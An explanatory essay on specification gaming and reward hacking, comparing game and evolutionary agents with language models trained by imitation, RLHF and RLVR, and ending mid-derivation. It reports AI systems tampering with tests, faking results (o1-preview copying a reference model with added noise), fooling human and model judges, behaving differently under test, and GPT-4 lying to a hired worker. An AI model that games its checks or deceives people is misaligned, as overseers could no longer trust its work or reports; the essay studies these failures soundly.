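# Specification gaming in game-playing agents and in language models: is the behaviour new, and did training or capability bring it?

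## What specification gaming is, and how game agents and chat assistants were trained

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of an AI system, or scores well on it, while failing to do what the designer intended. The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent higher than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

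The learning algorithm worked properly here, but it was given the wrong number to raise. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, also blame the misspecified task, and by then they had collected around 60 cases. The circling is an exploit, a particular way of scoring well without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at a reward or a grader.

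Language models that write and run code now do comparable things, such as overwriting the tests that check their work. People disagree about whether this is the same behaviour as the boat's or something that only capable models do, and much of the disagreement depends on how developers trained each kind of system.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to score well in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or a computer. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually with some randomness. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one race, one game or one attempt at a programming task.

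Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward in an episode goes up on average. In symbols, it maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^{2}r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi$, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards after each step of an episode, up to the last step, $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the episodes the policy produces. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simplest algorithms run the policy many times, then make the actions that preceded high totals more likely and the others less likely.

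Each $r$ in that formula is a proxy reward, the score that the system computes, and no term represents the outcome the designer wants. In CoastRunners, the proxy was points and the desired outcome was a finished race. OpenAI conceded that researchers often use "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and this often does no harm. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) makes harm part of its definition, under which reward hacking occurs when pursuing the proxy makes the system worse at the true objective.

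### Four ways to train a system

A training regime is the kind of signal a model learns from, which can be examples to imitate, human preferences, or a score for outcomes. Regimes also differ in what the model can act on while it learns, which limits the exploits it can find.

Game agents mostly learned from scratch in a simulator. Such an agent starts with almost random behaviour, and the score shapes everything it does afterwards. In a racing game, it has no example of a finished race to copy and no prior information about what races are for. It can use every control the game offers and, through those controls, anything the simulator computes, including its bugs.

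OpenAI's 2016 post proposed remedies for the boat's behaviour, including learning from human demonstrations and from human feedback. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitated people would try to finish it too. Both methods later became part of the standard training for chat assistants.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts the model on a vast body of existing text until it gives high probability to the tokens that people wrote. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call this behaviour cloning, which means copying a demonstrator. Fine-tuning on example answers repeats the process with a smaller and better-chosen set. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,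 used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Together, these two stages make up imitation training. The text already exists, so the model's outputs cannot change it, and their results earn no score that an odd strategy could raise. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, argues that it is unhelpfully broad to treat closeness to the text as a reward and every unwanted output as an exploit, which seems right.

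Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each reply a number, such that the gap between two numbers predicts how likely a person is to prefer one reply to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise that number. An episode consists of one prompt and one reply, after which the reward arrives and everything stops. Leaving out an optional term that mixes in some pretraining, the quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ is

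$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first part is the reward model's score. The second, called the KL penalty, is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, which imitation training produced. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If training has made a reply a hundred times more probable than it was at the start, the penalty on that reply is $\beta\log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. A reply that the starting model would rarely produce therefore needs a much higher score to offset the penalty.

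Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. Without such a restraint, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a language model may exploit the reward model's errors and produce nonsensical text. Such errors are common. The InstructGPT team's reward models correctly predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training group about 70 per cent of the time. So the developers of the first chat assistants already expected some gaming and tried to limit it. The model could choose only the wording of one reply, so an exploit in that setting is a reply that the grader rates more highly than it deserves. The main candidate is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong.

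Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the model of human preferences with a program that checks the answer or the result. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. Their checker gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. For school mathematics problems, it compared the last number in the reply with the known solution. They kept the drift penalty, and when they weakened it, the models moved further from their starting point and average scores across their tests typically fell, which they describe as overoptimisation.

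*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied the idea on a larger scale. The training run sampled sixteen attempts at each question and compared each attempt with the group average. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen are correct, then subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The checker looked at the final answer for mathematics and ran test cases for code. Another reward covered formatting, but nothing constrained the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek also kept a drift penalty, but it set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and moved the reference point to the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could eventually end up far from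 where it began. Such training produces a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers or acts.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit them. A checking program has no learned errors of that kind, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names one remaining failure, solutions that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. The boat failed in the same way when it earned points without finishing the race. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, also notes that verifiable rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality".

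In mathematics, an RLVR episode is still one prompt and one reply. In agent tasks, an episode spans many steps, in which the model reads files, edits code, runs commands and sees the results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats the interaction history as the state, and a reply, a code edit or a tool call as an action. The reward may come only once, at the end, for completing the task, as in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues distinguish text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions that call tools or alter the environment. A model that can take such actions may be able to alter the tests.

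| Regime | Signal | What the system can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | Score from a game or simulator | The controls, and through them the whole simulator |
| Imitation training | Match with text that people wrote | Nothing |
| RLHF | Predicted human preference, minus a penalty for drift | The wording of one reply |
| RLVR, single answers | A program's verdict on the answer | One reply, including any code in it |
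| RLVR, agent tasks | A program's verdict on the result | Files, tools and other parts of a computer system |

The regimes in the middle of the table leave almost no room for exploits, but the later ones leave more. A language model on an agent task is in roughly the same position as the game agent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same diagram for both, with the language model in place of the policy. They start very differently, though, because the boat program learned from scratch, while a language model comes to RLVR after pretraining on text that includes plenty about software tests and how to cheat on them. Developers also combine the regimes. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on example answers, then with RLVR, then on more examples, and finally with a second round of reinforcement learning that added preference rewards for the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek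 kept that phase short because longer training on preference rewards risked reward hacking.

### Two senses of "reward hacking"

Researchers use the term for two different things, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains. In the first sense, training reinforces a strategy that scores highly on the reward but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Diagnosing this takes more than observing the model's behaviour, because it depends on which reward the training used and what the developers wanted from it. In the second sense, a model cheats on a task set in a prompt, often long after release, and a record of the session is enough to show it. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes another model. After some failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script so that it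 copied a reference model and added random noise to make the copy look fine-tuned.

Reward hacking in training and cheating on tasks often occur together, as when a flawed training reward reinforces cheating on tests and the finished model goes on doing it. But either can occur without the other. A preference model that slightly favours the word "genuinely" will lead an assistant to overuse it, which is reward hacking in training but not cheating on a task. The essay also cites experiments in which models learned to cheat on tasks although every outcome label in training was correct, and others in which training on documents about reward hacking was enough to produce cheating. It mentions a more speculative route, in which sound training instils a persistence that turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

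If a released model rewrites a test, that does not prove its training rewarded rewriting tests. The essay cites a paper that explains specification gaming with examples from training, then demonstrates it with released models that cheat at chess, without examining how they were trained. An exploit found during training is also weak evidence of how often the released model will use it, because the developers may have repaired the task or trained the model further.

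### The argument in three claims

The argument at issue is that exploits in language models are new only compared with chat assistants, and that they came with a change in training, not with greater capability. It combines three claims that could be true or false independently.

Specification gaming is an old behaviour, which a record of past cases can establish. Most of the older cases are exploits that training reinforced, so they are most relevant to the first sense of reward hacking. By themselves, they do not explain why any language model behaves as it does.

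It is harder to show that chat assistants lacked specification gaming than to show that they had it. Whether they lacked it depends partly on whether sycophancy counts, and partly on whether they had the opportunity, because an assistant that can only write replies has no test files to overwrite. A fair measurement would give older and newer models tasks that contain a usable exploit and compare their exploit rates, the share of attempts in which each model uses one.

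The claim that the training regime, not capability, made the difference is causal and the most contestable of the three. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how readily it does it. RLVR can change both at once. DeepSeek's run raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. If a model exploits more after training like that, the reward may have made it readier to exploit, or it may have become able to find exploits that it used to miss. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution where a poorer one would not. The most informative evidence is a sibling comparison, between two models that share a starting point but differ in later training. Some of the material for this is public, because Lambert and colleagues released versions of their models from each stage of training.

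There are three competing views on these claims. The first is that language models began to exploit their tasks, as game agents had for decades, when developers began to reward them for outcomes. The second is that capable models do something no game agent did, because they can work out how a grader operates and plan around it. The third is that chat assistants gamed their training all along by giving replies that pleased human graders without being better, so RLVR changed the form of the behaviour but did not introduce it.

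## The record from games and simulations

Most of the evidence that specification gaming is old is anecdotal. For years, researchers told one another these stories at conferences but seldom published them. An exploit usually spoils an experiment, so the researcher fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and reports the second result.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published what they believed to be the first collection of surprising results from digital evolution. Digital evolution means copying candidate programs or designs with random changes and letting the best ones produce the next generation. They wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32. Only two of their four categories amount to specification gaming. One covers badly specified fitness functions, the scores that decide which candidates reproduce,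 and the other covers bugs that evolution exploited. The other two cover solutions that were better than anyone expected and solutions that resembled something in nature.

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several such lists into one public spreadsheet. It started with 30 entries, and anyone could submit more through a form. It had about 60 by the time of the 2020 DeepMind article.

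*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a recent sequel whose co-authors include Lehman and Krakovna, presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Language models have started to appear, featuring in six of the 18 anecdotes in the chapters on reward hacking and on large general-purpose models. Only two of the six are clear cases of a language model gaming a score. The others include a model that supplies the reward for a different agent and one that remarks that someone seems to be testing it.

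In the older cases, the flaw could lie in the score, the simulator or whoever judged the result. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are fuzzy, because the score and the simulator together define the task.

### Badly chosen scores

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks and a small neural network to drive the joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, turning their potential energy into speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims, who contributed to the 2018 collection, solved the problem by letting each body settle before scoring began.

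Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and his first two definitions of a jump failed. He first measured the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. He then measured how high a creature raised the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched the high-scoring creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

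The CoastRunners boat belongs here too. Krakovna and colleagues treat its points as a shaping reward, a smaller reward that an agent collects on the way to the real goal. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless they have a particular form:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives each state a number for how promising it is, and $F$ is the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. If $\gamma$ is 1, an agent that returns to where it started loses exactly as much of this reward as it gains, so circling earns nothing. The boat, by contrast, gained points for each target and lost none on the way back round. Dharna and colleagues add that the layout mattered. With the targets placed differently, or without the lagoon, the same scoring would probably have done no harm.

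In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They tried a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else, but the arm learned nothing when it started with both bricks on the table, because random movements almost never end in a stack. So they added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, and counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table. One version of these rewards, used during development, measured from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down.

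The original paper mentions the flip in a single clause, as one of several mishaps. In another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. After Popov and colleagues corrected the rewards, the arm learned the full task in under 10 million steps, and the trained policies succeeded from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starts. Krakovna and colleagues use the flipped brick as their lead example but do not mention this later success.

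The closest precedent for language models that cheat on software tests is GenProg, a program that repairs buggy code by evolution. It produces variants of the broken code and favours the ones that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test function gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others. When researchers capped the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

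These exploits closely resemble the ones that alarm people now, but GenProg had no notion of a test or of cheating. It changed code and kept whatever scored well. So tampering with the grader is not, on its own, evidence that a system understood the grader.

### Bugs in the simulator

Sims's creatures also exploited errors in his physics simulation. His first simulator calculated motion by a simple method whose errors built up at high speeds, so some swimming creatures got free energy by twitching small body parts very quickly. When he tried to evolve jumping, the creatures exploited an error in the collision code and shot into the air by knocking two of their own corners together in a certain way.

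In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick stop with little stress on the aircraft and pilot, and he expected the search to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some controllers were applying so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, although the force would have torn a real aircraft apart.

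Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) give the best numbers for any of these cases in *Back to Basics*. They trained networks to play Atari games, including Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, a search method from the 1970s. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with about 1.7 million parameters, had each copy play one game, and combined the best 50 into the next network. They did three training runs for each game, and each run took ten hours on 400 processors.

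One network finished the first level of Q*bert and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For a reason unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game stayed on that level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

The exploit worked in only 8 of 30 test games, or about 27 per cent. The games began from slightly different positions, and the network got a low score in the other 22. This fits the paper's results table, where the best of the three Q*bert runs averages 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two runs average 16,673 and 5,137. A rival evolution strategy from OpenAI had the same amount of computation, and none of its three runs averaged more than 12,775. Finding the bug seems to have depended a good deal on luck.

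The same method also found a flaw in Q*bert's scoring. One network learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was right next to it, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn another, so it kept repeating the trick.

In 2019, Baker and colleagues published an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, walls and ramps. Dharna and colleagues recount that new exploits kept appearing as the teams trained against each other. The first playground had no edges, so the hiders grabbed a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to block doorways and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, which was the kind of ingenuity the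 researchers had hoped for. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the playground, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at just the right angle.

The reward in hide-and-seek was reasonable, since hiders received it for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. Box surfing counts as an exploit only because the researchers wanted strategies that a person might try in a real playground.

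Sometimes specification gaming cannot be detected from the score alone. Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, and in early experiments the rewards kept rising as they had hoped. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents were running out of the area in which the training program controlled them, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently for them. In another version, the reward counted damage to enemy shields, so the agents let the shields recharge and damaged them again.

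### Judges that could be fooled

Having a person judge the results, instead of using a written score, does not always prevent gaming. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017, in work that led to RLHF. A person watched two short video clips of an agent and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward from many such choices. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The person saw the scene from a single angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

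OpenAI's account describes such agents as tricking the evaluators. That describes the result fairly, but the agent did not need any idea of a person or a camera. The evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, and putting the hand in the right place was easier than learning to grip.

Automatic judges have the same weakness. One of the two clear language-model cases in the 2026 collection comes from ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began simple scripts with a comment claiming that they needed advanced skills, and the second model copied the claim into its label. The developers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

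Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. To keep the organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, he paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received those inputs but to reproduce quickly otherwise.

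Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' reproduction, and the organisms began performing them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally tracked each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors. So a system can behave differently under test without reasoning about tests, if the test looks different from the normal environment and selection rewards behaving differently.

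### Gridworlds that reproduce the failures

In all of these cases, someone found the exploit by accident. For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) deliberately built such flaws into small environments. Each environment is a gridworld, a board of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps per episode. Each has two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward $R$ and learns from it, but never sees the performance function $R^*$, which measures what the designers want. If the two functions differ, the environment poses a specification problem. In an ordinary experiment, $R^*$ exists only in the designer's head, so someone usually has to watch the agent to notice an exploit.

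One gridworld is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent should sail clockwise round a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can also earn 3 points every second step by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. This gives it about 150 points in a full episode, before a small penalty for each step, and sailing round the track earns no more. The performance function measures clockwise progress minus anticlockwise progress, so stepping on and off the tile scores roughly zero.

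Another environment is a garden of tomato plants, each of which has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent can water plants by walking over them, and it earns a reward for every plant that looks watered. The garden also contains a bucket, and an agent that puts it over its head sees every plant as watered and collects the maximum reward while the tomatoes dry out. In a different environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell whether it is there. The designers want the agent to take the long way round every time, but an agent that maximises its reward will use the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent.

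Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They did 20 runs of each and left out the worst quarter because A2C was unstable. Both algorithms became fairly good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden performance functions of the specification problems. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm can find out that the reward is wrong. Researchers have since put language models into the same gridworlds.

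Leike and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the whole exercise, which is that the agent cannot tell from its reward that the bucket is cheating. The bucket could be a device like a sprinkler, which really would water all the plants at once. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. They place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. They add that an exploit is even a good sign if the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a way to score.

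This seems right, and it limits what "gaming" can mean for these systems. Calling the boat's circles an exploit describes a gap between the score and what OpenAI wanted, not the boat's motives. A language model, by contrast, could detect such a gap if its prompt or pretraining gives it a good indication of what the developer wants.

### What a list can prove

The record shows that weak systems exploit flaws in their objectives. The agents in the gridworlds were networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and GenProg's search used no neural network. A system therefore doesn't have to be intelligent to game a test, or even to tamper with one. The old cases can't show whether capable models find their exploits differently.

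The record also gives no rates, because it lists exploits and nobody counted the experiments in which the system simply did the task. The 2018 collection is an extreme case. Its editors asked for surprising stories and then published what they call a "greatest hits" selection, which makes exploits look more common than they were. Most researchers, however, fixed their bugs and never told anyone outside their own group, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people. The growth of Krakovna's list from 30 entries to about 60 does not show that exploits became more frequent, since a popular list with a submission form will grow anyway.

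A few entries contain something like an exploit rate, such as 8 games in 30 for Q*bert. Each describes one trained system on one task, so combining them would not give a rate for game agents in general that could be compared with one for language models.

Anecdotes also change as people retell them. The best-known example comes from a safety test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told him that it had a vision impairment. The researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account, suggested hiring someone and operated the browser, as Dharna and colleagues explain, but early press reports described the model as deciding on its own to hire a human. GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself. The episode may not be specification gaming at all, though, since GPT-4 was not exploiting a score.

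The entries do not all come from reinforcement learning, as the cases above show.

| Case | Where the flaw lay | How the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking creatures (1994) | Score | Evolution |
| Aircraft braking (1997) | Simulator | Evolution |
| Code repair with GenProg | Tests | Evolution |
| CoastRunners (2016) | Score | Reinforcement learning |
| Lego stacking (2017) | Score | Reinforcement learning |
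| Grasping hand (2017) | Human judge | Reinforcement learning from human choices |
| Q*bert (2018) | Game bug and score | Evolution strategy |
| Hide-and-seek (2019) | Simulator | Reinforcement learning |

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning overlap in places. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that OpenAI's evolution strategy uses the same approach as a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm to estimate how to improve the network. But GenProg and Sims's creatures, which are very different from reinforcement learning, produced the same kind of exploit. All the cases involve optimisation against a score, with enough freedom to raise the score in ways the designer did not foresee.

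A system that is not an agent can also fit this description. CycleGAN is a pair of image networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. Its training penalised any difference between the original photograph and the reconstructed one. The reconstructions included details that the maps did not visibly show, such as the pattern of black dots on a particular roof. Dharna and colleagues describe how other researchers found that the first network had stored these details in the map as a faint signal, invisible to the eye, which the second network used to reconstruct the photograph. The networks learned this without reward or trial and error. However, they could store information in the map because they produced it themselves, and a language model in imitation training has no such opportunity.

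If optimising against a score produces exploits, we should expect them to appear once developers reward language models for outcomes. The record from games and simulations therefore supports the view that outcome rewards brought the behaviour to language models. But RLHF also optimises against a score, and the robot hand shows that using human judges does not prevent exploits, so the record gives about as much support to the view that chat assistants were already gaming their graders.

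Two of the newer cases suggest that what a system has learned beforehand also matters, though they point in different directions. In the first, Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's assessments of progress to reward an agent for exploring NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It was counted as succeeding 40 per cent of the time, far more often than expected, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters change shape at random, and the task counted as complete once a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this, and the researchers suspected that better exploration had exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

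In the other case, OpenAI trained a Minecraft model to imitate videos of human players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The model found a glitch that puts an unusable item in the inventory, and the reward still counted it. A version with extra training on the first few minutes of human play did not exploit the glitch. The researchers' explanation is that this training had already given it a strong tendency to craft items properly.

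Both explanations are guesses made after the fact, and neither experiment was designed to test them. Testing them would require agents that differ in capability but train on the same flawed reward. Pan and colleagues trained such agents in 2022.

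## The case that training by reward explains the change

If outcome rewards brought specification gaming to language models, something must have held it back in earlier models, and that restraint should weaken as developers rely more on outcome rewards. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works mainly on hypothetical future AI modelled on the brain, argues that the restraint came from training models to imitate human text.

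### Two ways to become competent

Random actions almost never accomplish anything difficult. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes claims that a system that does accomplish something difficult does so, in practice, in one of two ways. Either it searches for actions that bring about a result, as reinforcement-learning agents and planning programs do, or it reproduces actions that people have already found. A system that searches will use any method that scores, which is roughly what Byrnes means by ruthless. He cites DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming and says that people who built such agents in the 2010s will confirm this tendency from experience. A system that imitates people doesn't have it, because the people it imitates are mostly not ruthless.

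On this account, a model trained only by imitation responds to a bug by writing what a programmer would probably write next, which is usually an attempt to fix the bug. RLVR reinforces whatever made the tests pass, which could include editing the tests.

Byrnes applied this reasoning to chat assistants in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as incoherent or grumpy replies. He argues that lasting niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind because niceness in human writing usually lasts. RLHF then removes much of the incoherence and grumpiness, but it rewards both kinds of niceness alike, so both grow and the ratio between them stays the same. RLVR selects for success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to increase treachery at the expense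 of everything else.

He drew these proportions as pie charts without measuring anything. For the RLVR step, he relied on his general argument about reinforcement learning and on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated much more than earlier ones. His subject is also broader than specification gaming, since a model can overwrite a test file without planning to betray anyone. But his argument carries over fairly well, because the grader also scores a successful exploit as good work.

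Byrnes suggests thinking of RLVR as a trade-off in which developers make models more competent but worsen their ratio of treachery to niceness. He expects that fixing the bugs that let early models succeed by cheating will make this ratio worsen less for the same gain in competence. He doesn't know whether developers can avoid the worsening entirely.

The timing fits this view. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said, in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the next month. However, reasoning models were also more capable than their predecessors, so the timing can't show whether training or capability caused the change. Karpathy also said that RLHF could not run for long before the model learned to game the reward model, which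 supports the rival view that chat assistants had been gaming their training all along.

### How much RLVR changes a model

Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their ability from imitation, not RLVR. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he gives a made-up example in which imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing (about $10^{-100}$, inferred from his totals) to 0.1 per cent, and RLVR raises it from there to 90 per cent. Counting each doubling of the chance as one bit, imitation supplies 322 bits and RLVR 10. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* uses an older image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The lecture allows that training agents may take a larger share of the computing than this image suggests.

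Some experiments also support this view. Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model trained with RLVR could solve a problem, the same model without RLVR usually could too, given about a thousand tries. Liu and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite for some tasks, where the model without RLVR failed however often it tried. Byrnes warns that all these studies used older open models, so they are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. He also argues that a model heavily transformed by RLVR would reason in something close to gibberish, since RLVR does not reward readable reasoning, and that current models mostly still reason in recognisable language. A commenter on his post objected that a model's reasoning could stay readable even if the way it chooses what to do next had changed a lot, which seems right.

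Another commenter argued that RLVR could be to blame for the exploits even if it contributed little to the abilities, because bits are the wrong measure. A model's goals and habits might take very little information to specify and still matter far more than the millions of facts it learned in pretraining. Byrnes broadly agreed, although he pointed out that pretraining shapes goals as well. He thinks it is a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR has already caused obvious problems.

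### Bing's chatbot as evidence

Byrnes's example of what imitation produces on its own is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became known as Sydney. Byrnes says Microsoft trained it without any reinforcement learning. Sydney made death threats, which he calls a very human kind of craziness, unlike the single-minded pursuit of a goal that he associates with reinforcement learning.

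His only source is an online comment by the writer gwern, who inferred this from indirect evidence. Gwern noted that Microsoft seemed to have had too little time to set up RLHF, that Sydney fell into repetitive loops, as models without RLHF tend to do, and that Microsoft's public accounts of its safety work mentioned fine-tuning but not RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing it without more training. Both facts are consistent with gwern's guess but don't prove it. On 1 March 2023, a few weeks after the launch, the Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so at least some versions had gone through RLHF by then.

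So the claim is plausible for the original Sydney but unconfirmed. Even if true, it would be weak evidence, because Sydney's users weren't giving it programming tasks with tests it could edit.

### What the penalty for drift allows

A simple model of training makes Byrnes's argument more precise. RLHF and RLVR both commonly maximise a reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model, $\pi_0$. Averaged over the replies $y$ that a policy $\pi$ produces, the quantity to maximise is

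$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, consider the candidate

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and putting that into the first formula gives

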